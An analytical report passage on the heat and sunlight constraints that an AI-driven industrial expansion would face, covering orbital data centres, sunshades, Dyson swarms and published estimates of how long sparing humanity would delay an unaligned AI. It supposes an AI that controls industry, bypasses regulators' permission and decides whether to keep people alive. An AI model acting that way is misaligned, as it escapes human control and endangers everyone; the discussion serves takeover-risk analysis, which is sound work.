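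The solar panels contribute most of this heat. To deliver 250 W/m² of electricity, they absorb well over 1,000 W/m² of sunlight that would otherwise have missed Earth, and the panels and radiators emit all of that energy again. About 1.2 W of infrared would reach Earth for each watt of computing. Beaming the satellites' power down to computers on the ground would add as much heat. The upper atmosphere would absorb some of the infrared, and heat absorbed there warms the surface less, but this would reduce the warming only slightly.

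Present plans are too small for this to matter. Google's engineers expect dawn-dusk orbits to have room for terawatts of computing, far below the 640 TW heat budget. An AI expanding to hundreds of terawatts would have to use higher orbits. From geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, less than 1% of the radiators' infrared would reach Earth.

### Why computers can leave before smelters

A data centre takes in electricity and sends out information, which weighs nothing, whereas a steelworks in space would need ore launched from Earth or mined in space. Computers also use at least ten times as much power per tonne as typical industrial equipment, so launching a tonne of computers moves far more heat off Earth.

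An off-world data center would need only a modest data link to send back its results. If its chips used a tenth of a joule to produce each token (a fragment of a word), a gigawatt of them would produce ten billion tokens a second, or roughly 160 gigabits a second. In 2023, NASA sent data from orbit to the ground by laser at 200 gigabits a second.

Chip manufacture would be much harder to move, because chip plants need extremely pure materials and thousands of specialised suppliers. But an AI could keep making chips on Earth for a long time and launch them into space, because a processor that draws a kilowatt contains only about five grams of silicon. The silicon for a petawatt of computing would weigh about 5 million tonnes, which rockets could launch within a few years if factories in space made the panels, radiators and frames.

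An AI chip could probably withstand five years of radiation in low orbit. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, fired protons at one of Google's AI chips, a tensor processing unit (TPU). They expect a shielded chip at 650 km to receive about 750 rad, a unit of radiation dose, in five years. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, but nothing failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rad. The protons also flipped bits without warning, about once per 17 rad. For a chip in orbit producing one answer per second, that would spoil around one answer in three million. This is probably acceptable for running a finished model, but they think the effect on training needs more study.

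Radiation is stronger at higher altitudes. Forethought estimates a dose of 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year at 800 to 1,000 km. Within one or two years, that would add up to the dose at which the memory malfunctioned. Even higher orbits pass through the Van Allen belts, where Earth's magnetic field traps fast particles. An AI that moved to these altitudes to keep its heat away from Earth would need thicker shielding or more radiation-resistant chips.

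Repair is probably the largest practical problem today. One cluster of 16,384 processors at Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, which technicians dealt with as they occurred. Forethought assumes that about 9% of processors fail each year and that nobody can replace them in orbit, so a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power over five years. Commercial operators would have to launch extra hardware to make up for this. A loss of 9% a year would matter little to an AI whose industry doubled every few months, and it could build robots to do the repairs.

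Running a model for users suits satellites well, because each request is independent and a signal from low orbit arrives in a few milliseconds. Training is more sensitive to distance, because thousands of processors must constantly exchange results. The usual laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, while Google's engineers want about 10,000. The light a satellite receives from another falls with the square of the distance between them, so the engineers propose flying 81 satellites in a cluster 2 km across, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. In the laboratory they have reached 800 gigabits a second in each direction. Satellites flying this close together also have to avoid blocking one another's heat.

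At a larger scale, the speed of light becomes the limit. A petawatt of computing would need about 4 million km² of solar panels, and light takes about 7 milliseconds to cross a sheet that size, compared with about a microsecond to cross a large building. Light from the Moon takes 1.3 seconds to reach Earth. An AI would therefore keep the computers that steer its robots close to the robots, and some of those computers would have to stay on Earth as long as its factories did.

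### Orbital data centres in late 2026

The largest AI chips in orbit are single processors on test satellites. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched the first in November 2025. *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (O'Callaghan 2026) describes the satellite, Starcloud-1, as the size of a small fridge. It weighs 60 kg and carries an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor. Starcloud was running AI models on it within weeks of launch. The company eventually plans to build a large station from modules of about 40 megawatts each. Forethought thinks Starcloud's published cost estimates are too optimistic.

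Google launched the first prototype satellite for its Project Suncatcher, built with the satellite operator Planet, on 1 October 2026. A year of experiments is planned, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. The satellite carries four TPUs but generates only about 1 kW, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, so it can run one chip at a time for about 20 minutes. It has run Google's Gemma 4 model. Google plans to cool its satellites with heat pipes and radiators, but its engineers' 2025 paper left most of the thermal design for later. The next step is two linked satellites in 2027, according to *Google Uji Pusat Data AI di Orbit* (2026) in the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos.

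SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, to approve up to a million data-centre satellites. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) said the satellites would communicate mainly by laser and use several versions of the hardware. It approved the plan, now named Starmind, on 25 November. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the altitudes as 500 to 1,002 km. The highest satellites would therefore fly where Forethought expects radiation to wear chips out quickly.

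SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for building a constellation. In *Waiver Requests*, part of its application, it argued that it would use radio only as a backup and so would not keep other operators out. The FCC still set deadlines, which UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as 100,000 satellites by November 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. SpaceX CEO Elon Musk expects the first launches in the third quarter of 2027.

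In June SpaceX presented the first version, a satellite called AI1. Quartz (2026) reports that it is 70 metres across and should supply an average of 120 kW of computing, with a peak of 150 kW. Its solar panels produce 250 W/m², which implies an area of 600 m². Pumps would carry the heat to a liquid-filled radiator shielded against small meteoroids. A million such satellites would supply 120 GW, the figure in Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is about 1/170 of current human energy use.

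Tom's Hardware puts the radiator at up to 110 m². If both faces emit, and allowing for some heat from Earth, the panel would have to run at about 55 °C to shed 120 kW, which is just within Forethought's range for coolant, and at a little over 70 °C to shed 150 kW, which is above that range. SpaceX would therefore have to limit peak power, run its chips hotter than usual or fit a larger radiator. Kiplinger's *Orbital Data Centers Are About To Be Put to the Test* gives the area as 1,800 square feet, or 167 m², which would lower the temperature at 150 kW to about 40 °C. Either size is plausible. The Space Station sheds about 70 kW from 422 m².

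The satellite's claimed weight is harder to believe. SpaceX's specifications, which ORAC reposted in the aviation forum thread *SpaceX AI Constellation*, give 70 kW per ton, so at 150 kW the satellite would weigh a little over two tonnes. If its solar panels weighed as much per square metre as those on SpaceX's latest communications satellites, by Forethought's figures, they would come to 1.3 tonnes, and a light radiator would add about 0.3. That would leave roughly half a tonne for chips, structure, shielding and thrusters, but a rack of similar power on the ground weighs well over a tonne. To meet its specification, SpaceX would need lighter panels, much lighter computers, or both.

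Other companies are at an earlier stage. Blue Origin asked the FCC in March 2026 to approve up to 51,600 satellites. Newcomer's *The New Space Race* reports that the start-up Cowboy Space has a satellite in orbit to test beaming solar power to Earth by laser, and plans a rocket that would carry five racks of Nvidia processors. In China, the Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run an Alibaba language model in orbit.

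### The argument over cost

Estimates of the cost of orbital computing vary widely. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, said in the autumn that it could cost up to 100 times as much as computing on the ground. The investor Jim Chanos took this to mean $5 trillion per gigawatt. Musk expects that by around the end of 2028, companies will add more computing in orbit each month than on Earth. But SpaceX warned in its stock market listing documents that orbital data centres may never become commercially viable.

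Forethought compared the cost of computing on the ground and in orbit, counting chips, power, cooling and operation over five years. A gigawatt of computing would cost $37 billion to $43 billion on the ground. In orbit it would cost $48 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought wrote, so all three cases depend on SpaceX flying its Starship rocket many times. Forethought expects orbit to provide little of the world's computing before 2030 but possibly much of what companies add in the following decade.

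Using Starlink satellites as a guide, Google's engineers calculated that at $200 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about $810 for each year of use. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. Launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if Starship flew roughly 180 times a year. Harper cautions that at this price launch costs would no longer rule out the idea, but the other costs still have to be counted.

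Corio's factor of 100 looks too high for a mature system. Chips, at about $26 billion per gigawatt, make up most of the cost of computing on the ground, and they would cost about the same in orbit. Even with Harper's heaviest design and launches at $1,500 per kilogram, lifting a gigawatt would cost about $120 billion, which suggests a total of around four times the price on the ground. A factor of 100 would make more sense for small, custom-built satellites like the prototype, which may be what she had in mind. Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told NPR that he did not expect orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on the ground within five years.

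An expanding AI would care less about prices than about the energy, time and machinery behind them. Several commercial obstacles would also constrain it less. American regulators currently allow Starship 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt, and an AI that controlled industry would not need their permission. But hardware weight and chip supply would limit it as they limit SpaceX.

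### Getting rid of heat from Earth's surface

Industry that stays on the ground still has to fit the heat budget, unless Earth can be made to shed heat faster or absorb less of it. Dinkin suggested reflecting sunlight, making Earth emit heat more readily, or building fountains of molten salt that would radiate heat into the sky. He gave no sizes or costs, and nobody seems to have published a cost for radiators to cool the planet itself.

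The simplest approach is a white surface. Pale desert sand reflects about 40% of its 250 W/m² of sunlight. A surface that reflected 95% would send back almost 140 W/m² more, of which about 100 would get through the air to space. Offsetting 640 TW would take 6.4 million km² of this surface, about two-thirds of the Sahara. Cooling that much of the Sahara would almost certainly shift the rains that West Africa depends on.

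A radiator can also use the atmospheric window, a band of infrared between about 8 and 13 micrometres that passes through dry, clear air. Bare ground already emits in this band, so a radiator must be hotter than the ground to gain much. At 100 °C, a plate emits about 340 W/m² within the window, and roughly four-fifths of that escapes through desert air. Subtracting what the ground beneath would have sent out anyway leaves a gain of about 180 W/m². At that rate, 640 TW would need 3.6 million km², slightly more than the area of India.

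An ordinary hot plate would perform much worse. Wind would carry off a lot of its heat, and the air would absorb most of the infrared it emitted outside the window, so only about a fifth of the heat would go straight to space. The plate would need a coating that emits only within the window and a clear film to keep off the wind. Engineers have made both on a small scale. In 2014 a Stanford University group used such a coating to cool a surface about 5 °C below the surrounding air in full sunlight. Over millions of square kilometres, escaping heat would make the air rise and perhaps form clouds, which would block the window.

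### Radiators above the air

Almost no water vapour lies above 20 km, so most infrared emitted there escapes to space. A radiator at that height would need insulation on its lower face, which would otherwise only warm the air beneath it. The upper face alone would shed 1,300 W/m² at 400 K, which reduces the area needed for 640 TW to 490,000 km². At 600 K it would shed 6,600 W/m², and the area falls to 97,000 km².

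Nobody has built a tower 1 km tall, so supporting all this would need a new kind of structure. One idea is an orbital ring, which Paul Birch worked out in the early 1980s. A cable circles Earth slightly faster than orbital speed, so it pulls outwards, and magnets use this pull to hold up platforms that stay still above the ground. At an altitude of 300 km, the ring would be about 42,000 km long, and a radiator strip 2.3 km wide along it could shed 640 TW at 600 K.

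Getting the heat up there would be harder than shedding it. The pressure at the bottom of a water-filled pipe 20 km tall would be about 2,000 atmospheres. Steam is far lighter and could rise, condense at the top and run back down, but carrying 640 TW this way would take about 280,000 tonnes of steam a second, more than the flow of the Amazon. Pumping the heat from 300 to 600 K would also take at least as much energy as the heat itself, and the radiators would have to shed that energy too. An AI able to build such a ring could more easily put the machines on it, or send them further out.

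### Sunshades

Blocking sunlight would make far more room for heat per tonne of material. A shade that removed about half a percent of Earth's sunlight would offset 640 TW. The natural place for it is near the point 1.5 million km towards the Sun where the gravity of the Sun and Earth lets a spacecraft keep pace with Earth. A shade there would need an area of roughly a million km².

A sunshade in space is the only option with a published cost estimate. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed a cloud of trillions of thin discs, each weighing about a gram, that would cut the sunlight reaching Earth by 1.8%. He estimated that the discs would weigh 20 million tonnes in total and cost a few trillion dollars over about 25 years, assuming cheap electric launchers. With the same design, offsetting 640 TW would take about 6 million tonnes. Each kilogram of shade would offset about 100 kW of heat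 on the ground, about 300 times what a kilogram of the best radiator Forethought considers could shed in orbit.

An AI could therefore gain extra doublings on Earth with fairly little effort. Blocking 5% of the sunlight would let industry release another 6 PW of heat, about three doublings above the heat budget. Plants would lose 5% of their light, and rainfall would probably decline too, because sunlight drives evaporation over the whole ocean while industry releases its heat in a few places. A better shade would let visible light through and block only near infrared, which carries about half of the Sun's energy and which plants can't use for growth. In principle, that could offset tens of petawatts. No one has made a film that does this at anywhere near the necessary scale.

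A shade also needs maintenance. Sunlight pushes on the discs, so they have to steer constantly, and Angel expected them to last about 50 years. If the shade failed while industry was releasing an extra 6 PW, the planet would head towards roughly 9 °C of warming. The oceans would delay most of that warming by years, which should give the AI time to shut its plants down.

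## Keeping sunlight on Earth through a swarm of collectors

The collector swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, made from Mercury's rock, would cover a sphere at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Once complete, it would leave Earth in the dark. To spare Earth, an AI would have to let sunlight through and also keep the swarm's own infrared radiation off the planet, and the second is probably harder.

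### Earth's share of the Sun's light

Earth fills the same share of the sky seen from the Sun as it receives of the sunlight, one part in 2.2 billion. With R for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun (150 million km), that share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, uses this figure for the loss from leaving a hole in the swarm and compares it with a tiny gift out of a billionaire's fortune. Yudkowsky took the number from an OpenAI model and checked only its rough size, but it is correct.

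But it measures the light that lands on Earth, and the hole that lets this light through has to be much bigger. No published estimate seems to account for this, so the sizes and losses below are calculated with simple geometry from the dimensions of the Sun, Earth and their orbits.

### Why the gap has to be larger

The Sun is a disc in the sky and not a point. It is 109 times as wide as Earth, and every spot on the day side receives light from the whole disc. The rays that reach Earth therefore form a cone, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At distance r from the Sun, the radius of the cone is

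h = R_S (1 − r/d) + R (r/d),

where R_S is the Sun's radius, 696,000 km. At Mercury's distance, 58 million km, h is about 429,000 km, or 4.3 × 10⁸ m. A round gap of that size takes up (h/2r)², or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, of the sphere. This is 30,000 times the usual figure.

If the gap's share of the sphere were only as large as Earth's share of sunlight, its radius would be about 2,500 km. People on Earth would see one thirty-thousandth of the Sun's disc through it, and noon would be about as bright as a dozen full Moons. Keeping the Moon lit too, for animals that depend on moonlight, would take a gap covering 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, nearly twice the area needed to keep only Earth fully lit.

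*Welfare Biology and AI*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways to let sunlight through to Earth. In one, the builder leaves an empty band all the way around the sphere of collectors, so that sunlight reaches Earth throughout its orbit. In the other, collectors use thrusters to move aside, so only the spot currently in front of Earth has to be empty. The post treats the Sun as a point and estimates that the band would take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere and the moving gap 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the Sun's real width, the band has to be about 860,000 km across and takes up 0.74% of the sphere, about 170 times the post's figure.

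The cost depends on how far out the swarm is.

| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Radius of the gap | Cost of a gap that follows Earth | Cost of a fixed band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Earth's distance | 627,000 km | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2% |
| Mercury's distance | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74% |
| Venus's distance | 197,000 km | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18% |
| 95% of Earth's distance | 41,000 km | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03% |
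| Any distance, if the Sun were a point | | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.004% |

A swarm at Mercury's distance would lose only 0.74% of the Sun's power through the gap, though that is still 140 billion times the power humanity uses. A swarm further out would lose less light but need more collectors. At Venus's distance, it would need 3.5 times the area to catch the same sunlight.

### Recovering the light that misses Earth

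Only about one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through a round gap in the swarm at Mercury's distance hits Earth, and collectors further out could catch the rest.

The escaping light would be easiest to catch if the swarm left a fixed band open. The light would spread into a thin, flat sheet, and a ring of collectors on ordinary orbits slightly outside Earth's could catch almost all of it without ever coming between Earth and the Sun. At 1.1 times Earth's distance from the Sun, the ring would have to be about 5 million km tall and have an eighth as much area as the main swarm. Each square metre would receive about 550 W, compared with 9,100 W at Mercury's distance, so an AI would probably build the ring last, if at all. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), which studies how best to arrange the mass in a swarm, similarly finds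 that adding mass beyond a small, hot sphere brings very little extra return.

Heat from the ring would also warm Earth. If the ring radiated evenly, it would add about 12 W/m² over the globe and eventually warm the surface by about 10 °C, so the builder would have to aim the radiators away from Earth.

An AI could also close the gap and send light to Earth in some other way. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a question posted on a discussion forum in 2024, mentions the suggestion that an AI nice enough to spare Earth could probably redirect sunlight to it with little effort. Mirrors in the swarm would take up as much room as the gap, though. A mirror can't look brighter than the Sun, so mirrors at Mercury's distance would have to fill as much of our sky as the Sun does to give Earth full daylight.

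Lamps or lasers can be brighter than the Sun, so they could be much smaller. If a tenth of the sunlight collected to power them reached Earth as light, they would take about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of the swarm's output. But Earth would then depend on machinery that could go dark within minutes, whereas an untended gap in the swarm would close only gradually.

### Why a gap that follows Earth is awkward

The gap has to stay on the line between Earth and the Sun, so it must circle the Sun once a year. At Mercury's distance, this means moving at 11.5 km/s, whereas a collector in an ordinary orbit there moves at 48 km/s and completes a lap in 88 days. *If Anyone Builds It* raises this mismatch in speed as a difficulty. Collectors would constantly enter the gap from behind and leave at the front. A collector orbiting in the same plane as Earth would cross the gap every 116 days, taking about six and a half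 hours each time.

A fixed band has a different problem, which *Welfare Biology and AI* doesn't mention: every collector in free orbit would pass through it twice per lap. The plane of every free orbit passes through the centre of the Sun, and so does the plane of Earth's orbit, so the two planes intersect however steeply the collector's orbit is tilted. The post says the collectors could be simple mirrors without thrusters, but that relies on their orbits never crossing the band.

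The simplest way to keep the swarm from blocking Earth's sunlight is for panels to turn edge-on as they pass between Earth and the Sun. From Mercury's distance, Earth looks less than a hundredth of a degree wide, so a thin panel with its edge towards Earth blocks almost nothing. If the collectors are spread evenly over the sphere, a typical one passes between Earth and the Sun about once every thirty years, for a few hours. Even if it took a day to turn and another to turn back, it would lose only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of its lifetime output. The panels would need to be able to turn and track their positions, but any dense swarm needs that to avoid collisions.

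Collectors could also steer around the gap, as *Welfare Biology and AI* proposes. A collector might have to move hundreds of thousands of kilometres, compared with about 2,500 km if the Sun were a point, but the crossing would be known years in advance. If a collector on a steep orbit changed its speed by about 20 m/s one year before the crossing, it would reach the crossing point at a different time and miss the gap. For panels as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's, about 4 kg per square metre, the pressure of sunlight could produce that change in speed within a couple of months. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on swarms around large black holes, likewise concludes that small collectors can hold their positions using light pressure on their panels and the push from their own radiators.

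With the right orbits, most of this steering would be unnecessary. A collector that took exactly a quarter of a year to go round the Sun, slightly outside Mercury's orbit, would be in the same place on the same date every year. Its builder could choose a starting point that never put it in front of Earth. This would leave about 2% of the starting points empty on steeply tilted orbits, and more on shallow ones. It would work only in a thin layer of the swarm, because collectors at other distances would take a different time to go round the Sun.

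### Collectors held up by light

Sunlight pushes outwards on everything it hits. Both this push and the Sun's gravity weaken with the square of the distance, so a sheet that is light enough can hover at any distance from the Sun without orbiting. A perfect mirror must weigh 1.5 grams per square metre to do this. At Mercury's distance, a mirror of 1.6 grams per square metre would circle the Sun once a year, keeping pace with Earth. A swarm of these mirrors could therefore leave a gap that moves with Earth and lets sunlight reach it. Mirrors outside the plane of Earth's orbit would have to tilt slightly to stay in position.

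These weights are very low compared with kitchen foil, at about 40 grams per square metre, or the solar film that Binder designed for use on the ground, at about 100. Sunlight pushes a black solar panel only half as hard as a mirror, so the panel would have to weigh about 0.8 grams per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg's thinnest suggestion, an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, weighs five times the limit for a mirror.

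If an AI could make sheets this light, it would have good reasons to use them whether or not it cared about Earth. Mirrors covering the whole sphere at Mercury's distance would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁹ kg, less than a tenth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. If the AI used such sheets anyway, it could spare Earth's sunlight and lose almost nothing beyond the area of the gap.

### The swarm's own heat

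Even a gap that let through all of Earth's usual sunlight would not keep Earth habitable, because the swarm gives off the energy it uses as heat, except for what it sends out of the system in another form, such as the radio waves that *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* mentions. If a complete swarm radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about 1,361 W/m² of infrared from it, as much as it now gets from sunlight, in addition to the sunlight coming through the gap.

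*Welfare Biology and AI* leaves out this infrared when it describes a fully enclosed Earth cooling towards the temperature of deep space, with the surface frozen within months. By the radiation law, infrared at that strength would hold the planet at about 5 °C. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a third of the energy becomes useful work. If all of that energy left the Solar System with the probes, Earth would settle at about −22 °C. Plants would die in either case, more from lack of light than from cold.

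With a gap in the swarm, Earth would get both sunlight and the collectors' infrared. Earth absorbs 240 W/m² of sunlight today. Evenly spread infrared would add 340 W/m², almost all of which Earth would absorb. That would more than double its heat supply and, as *If Anyone Builds It* warns, cook the planet. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI also specifies that the light reaching Earth must not have been turned into infrared.

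The swarm would therefore have to send much less heat towards Earth than in other directions. Evenly spread infrared would deliver 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W to the planet, and the heat budget for one degree of warming is 640 TW, so the reduction would have to be about

1.7 × 10¹⁷ / 6.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 270 times.

If industry on Earth were already using half the budget, the reduction would have to be about 540 times. Extra heat equal to 1% of Earth's sunlight would warm the planet by about 2.7 °C with feedbacks included. *Welfare Biology and AI* estimates only 0.7 °C, which makes the task seem easier, because it leaves feedbacks out. The required reduction may be a little less than 270 times, because the atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared high up, as it would with satellites in low orbit.

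### Aiming the radiators

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), which made the case for searching for alien swarms by their heat, notes that the surfaces that collect energy, use it and radiate it can all be separate. Collectors close to the Sun could beam power by laser to factories elsewhere. An AI would therefore have a lot of freedom over where and in which direction it released its heat.

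A flat radiator shines most strongly straight ahead and hardly at all along its own plane. It should face neither the Sun, which would heat it, nor Earth, which it would heat. It can always keep its edge towards both by lying flat in the plane that contains the Sun, Earth and the radiator. To cut the heat that reaches Earth by a factor of 270, it has to stay within about a tenth of a degree of edge-on. Spacecraft can point far more accurately than this, but keeping a huge thin sheet that flat would be harder.

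Reflective screens could hide the radiators that weren't flat enough from Earth. The five-layer sunshield of the James Webb Space Telescope lets through far less than a thousandth of the heat that falls on it, so the reduction itself is readily achievable. Even a radiator that faced Earth directly would lose less than 1% of its cooling capacity if its screen blocked everything within five degrees of the planet's direction.

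The backs of the collectors would also radiate heat. Mirrors would reduce this problem because they absorb little light. Mirrors that absorbed 5% would warm Earth by about 14 °C if their heat spread evenly, so they would need to cut the heat reaching Earth only about 14-fold, and the power plants at their focus could have better screens. Collectors would also need to hide their heat only part of the time, because about 31% of the outside of a sphere at Mercury's distance is visible from Earth at any moment.

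Aiming waste heat away from Earth gets harder as the swarm fills up. Radiators that stand edge-on to Earth send their heat sideways, and in a nearly complete swarm much of it would land on neighbouring collectors. The builder would have to make the radiators larger, run them hotter or move them to a layer outside the collectors. Nobody has published a design that does this for a whole swarm, so the extra mass is uncertain.

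### Peters's swarm beyond Earth's orbit

Collectors outside Earth's orbit would never block its sunlight. The only detailed study of how such a swarm would affect Earth is *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025), which calculates the temperature and power output of a sphere of solar cells. It uses a detailed balance, which matches the energy each surface absorbs with the energy it converts or emits. According to the trade publication pv magazine, which interviewed Peters, the cells would have a black layer behind them to shed heat. At Earth's distance from the Sun, such a sphere would reach about 400 K (127 °C) and convert at most 25% of the light.

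Peters found that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere were outside Earth's orbit. Smaller spheres either get too hot to work well or block too much sunlight. But a complete sphere that far out would warm Earth by about 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. The sphere would radiate infrared inwards as well as outwards, so Earth would receive heat from every direction, day and night, in addition to sunlight.

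The radiation law gives a similar result. A complete black sphere just outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by about 175 °C, and one at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would warm it by about 65 °C. A rise of 140 °C fits a sphere at about 1.2 times Earth's distance. A shinier inner surface would not help, because infrared trapped inside a closed shell reflects until the space is as hot as the walls. A complete sphere would be cold enough to keep the warming below 1 °C only at about 33 times Earth's distance, beyond Neptune, where it would need about a thousand times the area of a sphere at Earth's distance.

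Peters therefore suggests a partial swarm. Collectors covering 22% of a sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would yield 15.6 × 10²⁴ W of electricity, or 4% of the Sun's power, and would warm Earth by less than 3 °C. They would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon. That is about half a kilogram per square metre of collector, a layer 0.2 mm thick, so much thinner cells could greatly reduce the mass.

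The limit of 3 °C seems to depend on the panels losing most of their heat outwards. If they radiated equally from both faces, the warming would be 8 or 9 °C by the radiation law. Peters told pv magazine that all the relevant questions can be answered using conservation of energy, which suggests that his figure leaves out climate feedbacks. With feedbacks, 3 °C would become about 8 °C, and the surface would be too warm to be livable. Peters concludes that Earth would need a way to control its temperature. Sunshades could probably do this.

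The builder of Peters's swarm would give up 96% of the Sun's power, while an inner swarm with a gap and aimed radiators would give up less than 1%. Each panel would also collect much less power, because sunlight at the swarm's distance, 2.13 times Earth's, is 30 times weaker than at Mercury's. Peters was studying how a swarm of ordinary solar panels would affect Earth and did not try to minimise the builder's losses.

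An AI might still want surfaces beyond Earth's orbit if it needed to run its computers cold. Radiating the Sun's whole output at 255 K (−18 °C) would take a sphere about 2.4 times as wide as Earth's orbit. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* gives the area needed as that of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit, which is too small by a factor of nearly six, because a sphere of that size would have to run at 394 K. The radiators would surround Earth and warm it unless they faced away from it.

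Building a second layer to reuse the first layer's waste heat seems to bring little benefit. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds no benefit for computers that run on the theoretical minimum energy, and only some for less efficient uses.

### When the cost falls

For most of its construction, a swarm would need no gap to let sunlight reach Earth. Earth can lose about 0.5% of its sunlight and stay within one degree of its present temperature, and a swarm covering 0.5% of the sphere around the Sun would already receive 1.9 × 10²⁴ W, nearly 100 billion times what humanity uses. The swarm's infrared starts to matter at about the same point. If the swarm radiates evenly, its infrared alone would warm Earth by one degree once it handles about 0.4% of the Sun's output, although at that stage the infrared would partly make up for any sunlight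 the swarm blocked.

According to *Welfare Biology and AI*, Earth's light would be practically unchanged through year 27 of Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule and would fall by a few percent in year 28, with most of the loss in the last two or three years. If the swarm doubled every eight months, it would cover half a percent of the sun at around year 26, between seven and eight doublings before complete coverage. A faster-growing AI would go through the same doublings in less time, so it would have to design its collectors to preserve Earth's sunlight well before they blocked a noticeable amount.

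Sparing Earth's sunlight therefore hardly slows the early expansion, when lost time matters most. With a swarm at Mercury's distance, the AI permanently loses between one part in 70,000 and 0.74% of its output, and it needs some extra mass for screens and steering. If these made the collectors 10% heavier, the AI would need about a seventh of a doubling to make up for the extra mass.

The gap also needs upkeep for as long as anyone lives on Earth. A failed collector can no longer turn edge-on, and *Welfare Biology and AI* points out that a swarm would gradually block Earth as collectors broke down and drifted. Since Earth can spare half a percent of its light, the AI would need to keep the share of dead collectors in a complete swarm below roughly that level. If 1% of them failed each year, it would need to remove or repair each one within about six months. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*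 also warns that a disturbance could set off a chain of collisions, with debris from each crash causing more. An AI would want to prevent that for its own sake, and clearing away dead collectors would help.

Keeping sunlight on Earth would be harder if the swarm had many owners. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* suggests that a swarm could arise without a central plan, as many independent groups built collectors to meet their growing needs. Each group could block a negligible amount of light, but together they could darken the planet, so sparing Earth would require an agreement that they all kept.

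## How long each constraint would delay expansion

A gap in the collector swarm would slightly reduce an expanding AI's output late in the expansion. The heat limit would delay the AI near the start, because its industry would have to keep growing somewhere less convenient than Earth. Guesses at the length of this delay range from a few hours to about three years.

### Published estimates

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued online with Nate Soares about whether an AI would have reason to kill people. He guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for humans to survive would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". He thought people like Soares, who expect technology to advance far faster, should expect a delay of hours or days, though he found their view implausible. He called the question complicated because the answer depends on how quickly AI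 and industry take off. He thought most of the delay would come from the by-products of rapid industrialisation, and that the energy in the biosphere was negligible by comparison.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes in 2025, thinks that keeping people physically alive in shelters, without keeping the planet intact, would delay an AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He explained that the AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause to move people in, and then continue, so the delay would be roughly the time needed to gather everyone. Uploading people would take about as long, since the AI would still have to reach and scan them all. For leaving Earth undamaged and doing more of the growth in space, he estimated a delay of under three years and probably under one.

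A month seems short for moving eight billion people. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year, so flying everyone to shelters at that rate would take more than a year and a half. The AI would therefore have to put shelters close to where people live. Growing everyone's food under lamps would also take up to 100 TW, about a sixth of the power industry could use at the heat limit. Losing that power would delay the AI by a quarter of a doubling, which is four days if industry doubles every two weeks and three months if it doubles every year. Greenblatt's estimate of a month is therefore believable for a very fast expansion but not for a slow one.

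Other figures fall in the same range. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) proposes a way to give an AI a reason to spare people. In the discussion, Matolcsi said he would be surprised if keeping humanity alive delayed expansion by more than a year. A critic there expected the AI to lose a lot by starting on a planet it couldn't freely rebuild, but didn't estimate the delay. In a separate debate about dismantling the Sun, one participant used two years as a working figure. Greenblatt's upper bound of three years seems to be the highest figure anyone has offered.

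These are all judgements, and nobody has published a calculation behind them. According to *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, almost nobody works out how long advanced AI would need to build a particular technology. Epoch AI could name only one public example that starts from explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on solar power. It recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, estimating how long the work would take, and then varying the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes.

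### A simple model of the delay

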